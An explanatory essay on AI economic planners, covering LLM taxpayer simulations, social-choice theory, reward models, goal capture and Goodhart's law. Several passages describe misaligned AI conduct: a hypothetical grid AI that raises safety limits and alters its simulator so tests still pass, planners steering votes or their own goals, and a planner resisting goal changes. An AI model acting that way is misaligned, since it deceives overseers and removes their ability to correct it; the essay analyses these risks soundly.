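The experiment avoids choosing ε, but its use of majority voting still builds in a goal. A majority vote counts how many people prefer a rule, not how much they care, and the three poorer players can always outvote the richer one. The players also voted on a game they had just played, whereas voters judging a real economy would know much less about what the alternative would have been like.

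### Language models as taxpayers

More recent experiments use language models as the taxpayers. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers by giving a small language model a different biography for each, based on US census data. One worker might be a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The workers choose how many hours to work, and another copy of the model adjusts the tax brackets after they have had time to adapt.

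Saez-style tax schedules outperformed this planner in both tests in Karten and colleagues' detailed results, although their abstract claims that the planner improves on Saez's solutions. In the test with the seven US federal brackets, the AI's schedule raised the welfare score by 93% over current US rates, and a search that started from that schedule found another that raised the score by 114%. Overall, the AI came within 10% to 35% of the best Saez-style result.

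The size of these gains means little outside the simulation. In the test with seven brackets, a language model judged whether each worker was satisfied with their taxes, and dissatisfied workers lost a fixed amount of wellbeing. Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket halved a worker's wellbeing. The planner could therefore gain a great deal just by avoiding the penalty.

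Another flaw in the objective is that its score can rise when a worker becomes worse off. To favour the poor, it divides each worker's wellbeing by their income before tax. A worker with a wellbeing of 8,000 and an income of 40,000 adds 0.2 to the score. If she works half as much, and her wellbeing falls to 6,000 and her income to 20,000, she adds 0.3.

When the simulated workers could elect the planner, two workers in a society of three formed a majority and kept putting each other in charge, while the third worker's wellbeing was about 25% lower. *TaxAgent* (2025), a separate project, reports that its language-model planner beat the Saez formula and the other tax systems in its own simulation. These results do not settle which method would work better on real people, because each project tests its planner on different simulated ones.

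That depends on whether language models behave like the households they imitate. *S²-MAS* (2026) uses such models to simulate how 1,060 urban households divide the extra money from China's October 2018 income-tax cut between spending and saving. In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a household's history and current economic conditions and asked them to predict outcomes such as its spending after the 2008 stimulus payments or a worker's earnings after losing a job. They compared these predictions with what American households reported in six large surveys.

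On numerical questions, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, made errors 12.2% smaller than those from assuming that nothing would change. An older statistical method trained on the survey data reduced the error by 19%. On the numerical questions about responses to policies and shocks, Fable 5.1's errors were 13.6% smaller than those from assuming no response. The models also consistently guessed too high on some questions and too low on others.

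Huang and colleagues found that extra training on survey data and averaging many predictions let a much smaller model cut the numerical error by 24%. The improvement also held for policy questions outside its training data, so simulated households will probably become more realistic. For now, a planner that chose taxes by testing them on such households would base its choices partly on the models' mistakes.

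## Who decides the goal, and whether many people's aims can be combined

An AI planner could serve its operator perfectly and still do great harm to everybody else. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) therefore distinguishes *direct alignment*, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it pursues the goals of society, counting everybody it affects. In one example, the operator of a social network tells an AI to keep users engaged, and the AI does so with posts that polarize them politically. If the operator is dismayed, direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and carries on, the AI is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed.

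The two would coincide if society itself operated the AI and could rank every pair of outcomes, or if the operator were an altruist who wanted exactly what society wanted. But Korinek and Balwit point out that if the altruist misjudges what society wants, or society changes its mind, the altruist becomes a dictator. Society therefore needs some procedure for turning many people's aims into one goal.

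### Three voters and three goals

Suppose Hana, Ivo and Jun must decide whether the planner should prioritize growth, equality or the environment. Hana ranks them in that order. Ivo puts equality first, then the environment, then growth. Jun puts the environment first, then growth, then equality.

Hana and Jun prefer growth to equality, so growth wins that vote by two to one. Equality beats the environment with the votes of Hana and Ivo, but the environment beats growth with the votes of Ivo and Jun. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A cycle like this lets the chair of the meeting choose the winner, because if two goals are put to a vote and the winner then faces the third, the third always wins.

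In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no cleverer rule can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem covers any rule that takes each person's ranking of three or more options and produces a ranking for society, in which an option that ranks above a second also ranks above everything below the second. Arrow asked such a rule to meet four conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
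- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society follows whatever the others want.

He proved that no rule can meet all four when the number of people is finite. Majority voting fails because its results can be circular. The *Borda count*, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, avoids circular results but violates independence. Suppose three people rank growth first, equality second and the environment last, while two rank equality first, the environment second and growth last. With two points for a first place and one for a second, equality wins by 7 points to growth's 6. If the two people then move the environment to last place, growth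 gains 2 points and wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank growth against equality.

Majority voting still works well when people's rankings are similar enough, as they might be in a given society. But even a superintelligence could not find a rule that always meets the theorem's conditions, because none exists.

### Comparing strengths of preference

Arrow's conditions allow only rankings, so a rule's result cannot depend on whether Ivo thinks growth is a disaster or only slightly worse than the environment. Suppose each person also gives 10 points to their favourite goal, 0 to their least favourite, and a score in between to the third.

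| | Growth | Equality | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ivo | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Jun | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 13 |
| Total if Jun's points count double | 18 | 18 | 23 |

The totals break the circle, and equality wins. But this assumes that 10 points mean as much to Jun as to the others. If Jun cares twice as much, the environment wins. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility remains if each person has a numerical scale but nobody can compare the scales. If the scales are comparable, adding up the points satisfies natural counterparts of all four conditions.

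John Harsanyi gave a reason for adding, rather than combining the numbers in some other way. In his 1955 theorem, choices between gambles measure how strongly people feel. If Hana is indifferent between getting equality for certain and an 80% chance of growth with a 20% chance of the environment, then equality gets 8 on her scale. Harsanyi assumed that each person chooses between gambles so as to maximize expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities, and that society does the same. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everybody in it is. It follows that society's score, up to a constant, must be

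W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is a fixed weight. The theorem doesn't say what the weights are. Equal weights make sense only if the scales are comparable, which is the question that Jun's points raised. An AI that knew people very well might compare them better than anyone can now, though it is unclear what would count as checking its answer.

Harsanyi's result also restricts how a planner can favour the worse-off. Suppose a coin toss would give one of two people a wellbeing of 100 and the other 0, while a safe policy would give them 49 each. If wellbeing measures expected utility, both people prefer the toss, which is worth 50 to each of them on average. A planner that adds up the square roots of wellbeing, to give priority to the worse-off, scores the toss at 10 and the safe policy at 14, so it would choose the safe policy against both people's preferences.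 The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's result. If two patients need one ventilator equally, a weighted sum with equal weights scores tossing a coin for it the same as giving it to the first patient, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. Anyone who agrees with Diamond has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions, most plausibly the one about how society chooses between gambles.

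### Efficiency and personal liberty

Even a unanimous preference can conflict with letting people run their own lives. In Sen's 1970 example, either a prude or his lewd neighbour could read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, because the idea amuses him, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. Both therefore prefer that the prude read it rather than the neighbour, but if each decides for himself whether to read it, the neighbour will and the prude won't.

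If each man decides about his own reading, the prude leaves the book alone and the neighbour reads it. Yet both men would prefer the prude to read it instead, so the outcome is not Pareto efficient. Sen proved that no rule can, for every possible set of preferences, give at least two people the final say over one private matter each, follow every unanimous preference, and avoid ranking the options in a circle.

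A planner that aimed only at efficiency would pay the prude to read the book and tax the neighbour's copy. The two men might also agree to this themselves, but then somebody would have to check that the prude was reading. It would probably be better for the planner to ignore what people want for other people's private lives. Parson's planner already needs to separate those wishes from the rest to avoid counting popular people more than once. However, a planner that ignores them will sometimes refuse a change that everybody concerned would welcome.

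### How alignment researchers have used these results

AI companies already combine people's judgements when they train chatbots. People choose the better of two answers, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they choose. The company then trains the chatbot to get high scores. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, argues that this is a collective decision and that developers should use the theory of voting to decide who gives feedback, what they are asked, and how to combine their answers.

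Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what researchers have found since. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, this method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted rate of winning comparisons matches its actual rate, and an answer with a higher rate needs a higher score. The method therefore tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. It also shares a weakness of the Borda count, which is that adding an option can change how two others rank. In the example with five people, growth beats equality by three votes to two, but it loses that lead when the environment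 is added to the list. An AI planner that drew up the list of candidate goals could therefore influence the result by choosing what to include.

A real reward model uses one set of internal settings to score every answer, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. The proof constructs a case of this but does not show how often it happens in practice. Still, a planner that learns its goal from people's choices could break the least controversial of Arrow's conditions.

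The method can also miss how strongly people hold their preferences. If each person makes only one comparison, a population in which nobody cares much looks the same as one split into two passionate halves. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart, so a planner could learn much more about what people want by asking each of them for one more comparison.

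The survey discusses choosing the goal by lottery when majority preferences form a cycle. Hana, Ivo and Jun would each have a one-in-three chance of getting their favourite goal, and no other lottery would beat this one on average in a majority vote. The approach suits a chatbot, which can answer millions of questions differently, better than it suits an economy, where a planner that drew a new goal every few years might abandon a half-built sea wall.

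In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they might be able to compare people's preferences. He is more worried about impossibility results in population ethics, which hold even when everyone's wellbeing is known. For example, if ten people each have a wellbeing of 100, raising them to 101 and adding 990 people with lives just worth living, at 1 each, does not seem to make things worse. Giving all thousand people 3 each seems better still, since total wellbeing is higher and equally shared. But most people would say that ten people at 100 are better than a thousand at 3. These three judgements form a cycle, so no objective function that ranks every outcome can be consistent with all three. An AI that learned its objective function from people's judgements would have the same problem.

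Eckersley's remedy is an objective that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked or assigns probabilities to the possible rankings. At least two of the three comparisons must stay open. If the planner declined only to compare the ten people with the thousand, the first two judgements would still imply that the thousand are at least as good. When the planner cannot rank its options, it might do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a better option. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. In an economy, even doing nothing benefits some people and harms others.

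Korinek and Balwit also accept an incomplete ranking, but theirs is incomplete because people disagree. The AI follows society's preferences where people generally agree, and existing law or politics has to settle the rest. Hana, Ivo and Jun disagree about every pair of their goals, so this rule would not choose among those goals. But all three would presumably reject maximizing steel output, so the rule would exclude it. Korinek and Balwit see human rights as a partial agreement of this kind, which protects certain things and leaves other choices open. They expect larger groups to agree on less, though they think nearly everybody in the world would agree on avoiding human extinction. Such a ranking can exclude terrible goals, but it gives little help in deciding how much to tax the rich.

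### Could voters set four numbers?

Parson hopes to make the remaining disagreement manageable by reducing it to four numbers, for inequality, time, risk and the environment. He suggests that a legislature could set and periodically revise them, or that they could be an issue in elections. Juries of randomly chosen citizens, or an expert agency following broad aims set by law, could also choose them. He warns readers to be sceptical of his optimism, given the stakes.

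Voting works well for setting a single number. Suppose five legislators want the planner's aversion to inequality to be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their own choice in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The middle legislator's choice of 1 then beats every alternative. It beats 1.5 with the votes of the three who want 1 or less, and it beats 0.5 with the votes of the three who want 1 or more. Majority votes can't form a cycle that someone could exploit, and nobody gains by exaggerating, since the result is still 1 if the legislator who wants 3 asks for 30. Voting can lose these advantages if preferences have more than one peak. A legislator might want a wetland either fully protected or fully drained, and think half-draining it is worse than both.

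With several numbers, the stability usually disappears. For example, suppose aversion to inequality and the weight on the environment are each set on a scale from 0 to 10. Hana wants 3 for both, Ivo wants 7 and 3, and Jun wants 5 and 7. Each judges a proposal by its straight-line distance from what they want. The planner starts at 5 and 4, a reasonable compromise, and the chair then proposes three changes.

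| Inequality, environment | Distance from Hana's choice | Distance from Ivo's choice | Distance from Jun's choice | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 (start) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | |
| 3, 5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | Hana and Jun |
| 7, 7 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Ivo and Jun |
| 7, 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.3 | Hana and Ivo |

Each change wins by two votes to one, but all three voters like the final setting less than the one they started with. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters prefer proposals closer to their own ideal setting on two or more scales, some series of majority votes leads from any setting to any other, unless there is a setting that no alternative can beat. Such a setting is rare, because it exists only if the voters' ideal settings balance around it almost perfectly.

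The theorem shows that these paths exist, not that legislatures follow them. The three voters would all vote to return to the starting point if the chair let them, and voters who saw where the chair was heading could reject the first change. Real legislatures also have rules about who may propose what. But an AI planner would be well placed to find such a path, since it would know what every legislator wanted and how each setting would affect the economy. Letting it choose which proposals reach a vote would give it much of the power that the vote was supposed to leave with humans.

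One reply is to vote on each number separately. The middle choice is 5 on inequality and 3 on the environment, and neither can lose a vote on its own scale. This makes the outcome more stable, but Hana and Jun would both prefer 4 and 4, and nobody may propose that because it changes two numbers at once. The outcome also depends on how the questions are divided. If the legislature voted first on the sum of the two numbers and then on the difference between them, it would end up at 5 and 5.

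With three or more numbers, separate votes can produce a result that everybody likes less than another possible one. Suppose each of three voters wants a different number set at 3 and the other two at 0. Two of the three vote for 0 every time, so all the numbers end up at 0. That result is a distance of 3 from what each voter wants. All three would be happier with every number at 1, which is only about 2.4 away. Parson's numbers also interact, because a higher aversion to inequality can raise the discount rate. Legislators voting on one would need to guess how the vote on the other would go.

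Democratic control is still possible despite these problems. Legislatures pass budgets containing thousands of numbers, and the results are usually tolerable. But the result depends heavily on the procedure used to reach it, so choosing the procedure is part of choosing the planner's goal.

### Democratic AI

Researchers at DeepMind tried a different approach in 2022, letting an AI search for a policy that would win votes. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) gives the details of this experiment, which is the one with the shared pool of coins that Tacchetti and colleagues describe.

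Groups of four people played for real money over ten rounds, and each coin that a player put into the pool became 1.6 coins. When the pool was shared equally, a contributor got back only 0.4 of a coin for each one put in, so players earned more by keeping their coins and taking a share of what others gave. Contributions fell over time under this rule. A second rule returned 1.6 coins to players for each coin they put in, which removed this incentive but preserved the gap between rich and poor players. A third rule, called *liberal egalitarian*, paid players according to the fraction of their coins they gave. Under this rule, poorer players gave more as the game went on, but the richest did not.

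To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained the AI on simulated players, tested its rule on real people, added the new data to the simulation and repeated the process. In the final tests, the votes helped determine which rule the players used in further rounds.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Each player's own contribution, multiplied by 1.6 | 60.8% |
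| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Trained human referees | 63.3% |
| Rule from an AI trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% |

The human referees had about an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote they won. They lost partly because they did too little to reward poor players who gave most of what they had. The AI's win over the liberal egalitarian rule was narrower, and when the poorer players had only 2 coins each, there was no reliable difference between the two.

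The last comparison is the most relevant to majority rule. An AI trained on selfish players learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. But when real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everybody lost, including the poor. The majority did better under a rule that kept the rich player involved. But this rule protected the rich player because that player had contributions to withhold, and many minorities in a real economy have little that the majority needs. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective, so somebody must again decide what to protect. They also say their results do not support "AI government" and that elected people should remain responsible for putting policies into practice.

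In a later experiment, some of the same researchers trained an AI to manage a shared resource that would run out if players took from it without giving back. This time they trained it to maximize the players' total return instead of votes. The AI gave less to players who failed to give back, but only temporarily, and was more generous when the resource was plentiful. People earned more under it than under simpler rules. The researchers then wrote an understandable version of its policy, which performed about as well and was more popular. This is encouraging for a planner that has to explain itself, though a rule for four players is much easier to explain than a plan for millions of products.

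### Capturing the goal

Parson considers capture the biggest risk in setting the planner's objective. Firms now lobby for individual tariffs and tax exemptions, but a single planner would control nearly everything worth lobbying for. He finds this ironic, since the planner is supposed to stop firms from profiting from market power. Anyone who could shift its decisions even slightly could become enormously rich or reshape society, and the planner's apparent neutrality might hide what they had done.

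In the bread-and-medicine economy, raising the weight on medicine from 1.9 to 2.1 was enough to shut the bakeries. A drug company would pay a great deal for that change, and few voters would notice it in the formula.

This is a good argument for Parson's four numbers. A drug company cannot easily profit from a higher discount rate, and voters can argue about what the rate should be. But it takes many technical steps to get from the four numbers to how much medicine to produce. For instance, somebody must estimate how much an illness lowers a person's wellbeing, and the company would lobby over that estimate instead. Parson recognizes the problem but can offer only general remedies, such as openness about how people design and train the planner, and a way for people harmed by the planner to challenge its decisions.

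Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, argue that power would pass to the people who do the technical work. Elected officials might tell the planner to improve health, but programmers would have to turn that into rules. Consider a cancer drug that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and gives a dying patient two or three more months. The planner would buy the drug under a rule to preserve life, but would spend the money on other patients under a rule to get the most health from each dollar. Officials would be accountable for the result but would depend on programmers to tell them what the rule did. The people who control the planner's data would also have power, because the planner acts on the information it receives.

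Gmeiner and Harper also expect politics to absorb activities that now take place outside it. If the planner set wages, unions would have to lobby it instead of bargaining with employers. Groups that now campaign against a company's pollution would also have to lobby the planner. They conclude that comprehensive planning is incompatible with democratic government. The argument is persuasive for a planner that controls wages, prices and investment. It is weaker for Pigovian Max, which leaves wages to bargaining. Democracies also already delegate some powerful economic decisions, such as setting interest rates, to experts with a legal mandate.

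Gmeiner and Harper's account of machine learning suggests a less visible kind of capture. Human officials would carry out the planner's recommendations and sometimes adjust them. The AI could learn from these adjustments what the officials really wanted and change its later plans to match. Gmeiner and Harper treat this as an advantage of AI planning. But if an official kept moving investment to his home town, the AI might start sending it there without being asked. No one would have rewritten the objective function, and the official might never have to admit what he was doing.

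Some safeguards could make capture harder. Gmeiner and Harper suggest allowing the planner to make only small changes in each period, mainly because its predictions will be unreliable. The same limit would give people time to notice if one industry kept gaining. Korinek and Balwit want society to impose rules directly on AI systems as well as on their operators. They note that bias is easier to establish in a lending algorithm than in individual loan officers. Auditors could similarly test a planner by running it twice on the same data, with only the names of two companies swapped. This would catch favouritism based on a company's name, but not a formula that favoured the company through some seemingly neutral feature.

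Parson's citizen juries would be harder to lobby than a legislature, because nobody would know in advance who would serve. But jurors would have little time to learn what the numbers do, and would rely heavily on whoever explained them. If the planner explained them, it could influence the choice of its own goal.

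## What goes wrong when a stated measure is pursued too hard

Even if nobody corrupts the planner's goal, the people who write it will probably leave something out. They will also have to rely on *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what they want. An incomplete goal can work well for a long time and then do great harm, and a more capable planner can reach that point sooner.

### Output and clean air

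Suppose people care about two things, output and clean air, and the correct formula for their welfare is

welfare = ln(output) + ln(air)

Output and clean air draw on the same 100 units of resources. At present, 20 units go to output, 20 go to keeping the air clean, and 60 are unused. The people tell an AI planner to maximize output and forget to mention clean air.

The planner first uses the idle resources, which raises output from 20 to 80 and welfare from 5.99 to 7.38. After that, output can grow only by using up clean air. The planner uses nearly all of it, and welfare falls to 4.60, well below where it began.

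| Stage | Output (the planner's score) | Clean air | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 60 units idle | 20 | 20 | 5.99 |
| Idle resources in use | 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| Half of the remaining air gone | 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| Nearly all of it gone | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| Best possible division | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |

The planner's score rises at every stage until 99. Welfare also improves a lot in the first stage, but this doesn't prove that the goal is right, because a planner with the correct formula would also begin by using the idle resources. The two goals lead to very different results only when there is no more slack, so early success is weak evidence for either. A real economy has plenty of slack, such as unemployed workers and wasted fuel, and an AI planner could produce years of good results just by removing it.

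A less capable planner might have stopped at 80 because it could not work out how to increase output further by sacrificing clean air, and it would then have done more good than the more capable one.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that the same thing happens in a wide class of cases. Their model makes these assumptions:

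- People value several attributes of the world, and more of any one of them is always better if the others stay the same.
- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The planner's score rises with every attribute that it mentions, but it omits at least one.
- The planner keeps going until its score is as high as it can get, or grows without limit.
- Pushing the attributes far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or unacceptable, however low people set the standard for "acceptable".

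The theorem then applies to any level of welfare, however low. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the planner will eventually push people below that level.

The example shows why. Take the starting welfare of 5.99 as the lowest acceptable level. Of all the divisions that meet it, the one with the most output has about 95.8 units of output and 4.2 of air. From there, the planner can still move a little more from air to output, which raises its score. The highest scores therefore all lie outside the acceptable range, and a planner that gets close enough to the maximum must leave that range. If people lower the standard to 2, the acceptable division with the most output has about 99.93 units of output and 0.07 of air, and the same step is still available. The argument works for every standard. (The example fits the theorem's exact conditions if one measures output and air by their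 logarithms, which have no lower limit.)

The conditions also imply that an incomplete goal is sometimes harmless. If output were a perfect substitute for clean air, so that welfare were the sum of the two, the planner could use up all the air without making anybody worse off. A legal minimum for the omitted attribute can also protect people. If a law kept air at 10 units or more, the planner would stop at 90 units of output and 10 of air, where welfare is 6.80. That is worse than the best division but better than the start.

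Adding attributes to the score does not help much if one is still missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends posts on a social network. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but they put only two of these into the score. Whichever two they choose, total welfare ends up lower than at the start.

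The theorem describes where the planner ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. A planner that stopped early, or was bad at maximizing its measure, could leave people permanently better off.

### Two remedies

The first remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the planner keep every unmentioned attribute as it is. Air would stay at 20 and output would rise to 80, so welfare would reach 7.38 and stay there. Any further rise in the score would be a real improvement, because nothing outside the score could get worse. But the planner has to know what the unmentioned attributes are, and in an economy nearly every useful change also affects something that nobody listed. A new bakery brings traffic, smells and competition for the bakery next door, so a planner that kept all of these constant would build nothing.

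The second remedy is to change the goal at regular intervals. People look at the current state of the world and name the attributes they would most like more of. When output is 80 and air is 20, moving a unit of resources to air adds about 0.05 to welfare, while the lost output subtracts about 0.0125, so people would tell the planner to improve the air. They would stop it at 50 and 50, because shifting resources either way would no longer help.

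This works only if the planner moves slowly compared with the people who supervise it. If they stopped checking while it improved the air, they might later find 99 units of air and 1 of output, which is as bad as the reverse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell must also assume that the planner is *efficient*, meaning that it takes from an unmentioned attribute only what it needs to improve a mentioned one. Without that assumption, it might ruin the air for a tiny gain in output, and the only way to rule this out would be to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome in their model. But the second remedy requires that people remain able to change the goal, so it would fail if the planner resisted.

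### Omissions and wrong weights

Some mistakes in a goal do less harm than this. Suppose people include air in the goal but give output twice its proper weight. The planner then chooses about 67 units of output and 33 of air, and welfare is 7.71 instead of 7.82. Even if output counts ten times too much, the planner chooses about 91 and 9, and welfare is 6.72, still higher than at the start. The loss is limited because the logarithm makes each unit of air more valuable as air gets scarce. The weighted sum in the bread-and-medicine economy did not do this for bread. It is therefore safer to include everything people value, with rough weights and increasing protection for whatever is running out, than to weight a few things precisely.

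A planner can also go wrong when its score rewards a useful means as well as the end. Imagine a town that stores grain for a feast worth 100 points. Each feast empties the barn, which takes about 100 days to refill, so feasts earn about 1 point a day. Officials add 5 points for each day the barn is full, since a full barn makes a feast possible. The planner then scores highest by keeping the barn full and never holding a feast. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a result with this structure, where a reward for the means only a twentieth as large as the reward for the end is enough to make the planner abandon the end. An economic planner given a bonus for investment could similarly keep building factories that make machines for other factories.

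### How much detail a safe goal would need

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to calculate how much people would have to tell a very capable AI to make its goal safe. The paper considers a fixed goal that scores outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them, and it defines a catastrophe as a result much worse than an AI acting at random would produce. That is a low standard, because a random AI is mostly harmless. For example, a robot that moves its joints at random just falls over, while a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world to achieve it.

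Their theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a safe goal must contain:

information ≥ D / p

Here D is larger when an arbitrary goal is less likely to lead to a good outcome, and p is a capable AI's best chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. Dividing by p accounts for the need for backup plans. If the AI can achieve a given outcome in only one situation out of a million, the goal must in effect identify about a million acceptable outcomes so that one is within reach.

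Suppose outcomes have a value of at most 1, safety requires an average of 0.5, and arbitrary goals yield about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the goal must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice because they treat an outcome as an entire future history. Specifying one might take terabytes, and a goal might need millions or billions of them.

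The size of the estimate depends on the assumption that you can't infer anything about how people feel about one outcome from how they feel about another. People's preferences are much more regular than that. Somebody who objects to poisoned air in one town will object to it in the next, so a short rule can cover an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the difficulty remains even when outcomes fall into groups and the AI can generalize perfectly within each group but not between groups. But a rule against poisoning people applies across groups too. The theorem gives a good reason to expect that a capable AI needs a more detailed goal than a weak one, but it does not show that such a goal is impossible to specify.

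In one example of a catastrophe, a company has an AI maintain the software that runs an electricity grid, and scores the AI on the number of power cuts and on regular tests of the software in a simulator. Most power cuts occur because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading is too high. The AI raises the limits, so there are fewer shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that its software still passes. Both scores improve while the risk of a huge blackout grows. The company could forbid each trick once it knew about it, but it could not list them all in advance.

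Marklund and colleagues also prove that an AI with limited capabilities can do better than no AI, even when its goal is imperfect. Developers can limit an AI by keeping its behaviour close to that of an earlier, safe version, or by stopping its training early. For an economy, this would mean accepting a worse score than the planner could achieve, and so giving up some of the advantage of a superintelligence.

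### Goodhart's law

Economists knew about this problem before AI researchers did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, joked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark became known as *Goodhart's law*. Most people know a later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that even a real regularity may collapse, because it may depend on institutions and habits that change when somebody tries to exploit it.

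Goodhart was talking about the money supply, through which central banks hoped to control inflation. The British government adopted this strategy in 1980, setting targets for a broad measure of money called £M3. According to *The 1981 Budget*, a history of the policy, the statistical link between £M3 and inflation had already broken down in the 1970s, while a narrower measure of money still tracked incomes. Ministers chose £M3 anyway because they hoped that announcing targets would lower people's expectations of inflation. The episode shows that a government can keep relying on a measure after it has stopped working, though it isn't clear proof that targeting broke the link.

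David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize. The distinction matters for an AI planner because the mechanisms need different remedies.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some error, so the highest scores are partly luck. Suppose the average mine holds 100 tonnes of ore and half of the variation in geologists' estimates is error. A mine with an estimate of 160 tonnes will hold about 130 on average. A planner that opens the mines with the highest estimates will, on average, get less ore than estimated, but it can correct for this by lowering its forecasts, and these mines are still the best choice.

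*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds in the usual range but fails outside it. Among people who work between 30 and 50 hours a week, those who work longer may well produce more. A planner that concluded from this that everybody should work 110 hours would get exhausted workers and ruined goods. This form is harder to anticipate because all the data come from the range where the measure works.

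*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Prosperous towns use a lot of electricity, but a planner would not make a poor town prosperous by leaving its street lights on all day. The planner can usually catch this mistake by running experiments that change one thing at a time.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure. If a planner pays building firms more when they report fewer accidents, some will stop reporting accidents. More data may not help, because the firms supplying it have changed what they report.

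The number of plans a planner compares also matters. If its formula wildly overrates one plan in a million, a planner that compares a thousand plans will probably never come across an overrated one, but a planner that compares a billion will find about a thousand and rank them above all the others. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a *strong* form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur, with frequent large gaps favouring the strong form. An AI planner's formula would therefore need to be free of rare, enormous errors, which testing on ordinary plans is unlikely to reveal.

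### Soviet targets in tonnes

Soviet planners could not write a separate order for each of millions of products, so they set many targets as totals, in tonnes, square metres or roubles. Managers earned bonuses for meeting these targets, and often met them in ways that were no use to customers. The economist Alec Nove wrote about the targets in a 1958 article, *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*.

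In the Soviet Union, steel mills with targets in tonnes made their sheet too heavy. A thousand tonnes of steel makes about 127,000 square metres of sheet 1 millimetre thick, but only half that area at 2 millimetres, so a mill that accepted orders for thin sheet had to do more rolling for the same credit. Transport firms with targets in tonne-kilometres sent lorries on pointless journeys. The country's leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about overly heavy chandeliers, because the target was in tonnes, and overly large sofas, because large sofas were the easiest way to meet a target in roubles.

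Historians report these cases, but many are close to anecdote, with no record of how many sheets or sofas were involved. The most famous story, in which a factory meets its target by making one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*.

The *Ryazan miracle* of 1959 is better documented. Officials in the Ryazan region reported that they had delivered 150,000 tonnes of meat to the state, three times the previous year's amount. To do this, they slaughtered much of the region's dairy and breeding herds and took cattle that farmers kept privately. They still fell short, so they bought meat from neighbouring regions with money intended for farm tools and construction. They promised 180,000 tonnes for the following year, and Khrushchev announced their success at a party meeting. With so much of the dairy and breeding herds gone, deliveries collapsed in 1960. Like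 the clean air in the example, the herd was not part of the target, so officials could use it up to increase meat deliveries.

Planners tried to correct the targets by adding others for the mix of products, costs and the wage bill, but each brought its own distortion. A target for lower costs, for instance, discouraged factories from making better products. As planners added more targets, the targets were also more likely to conflict, and managers had to choose which to miss.

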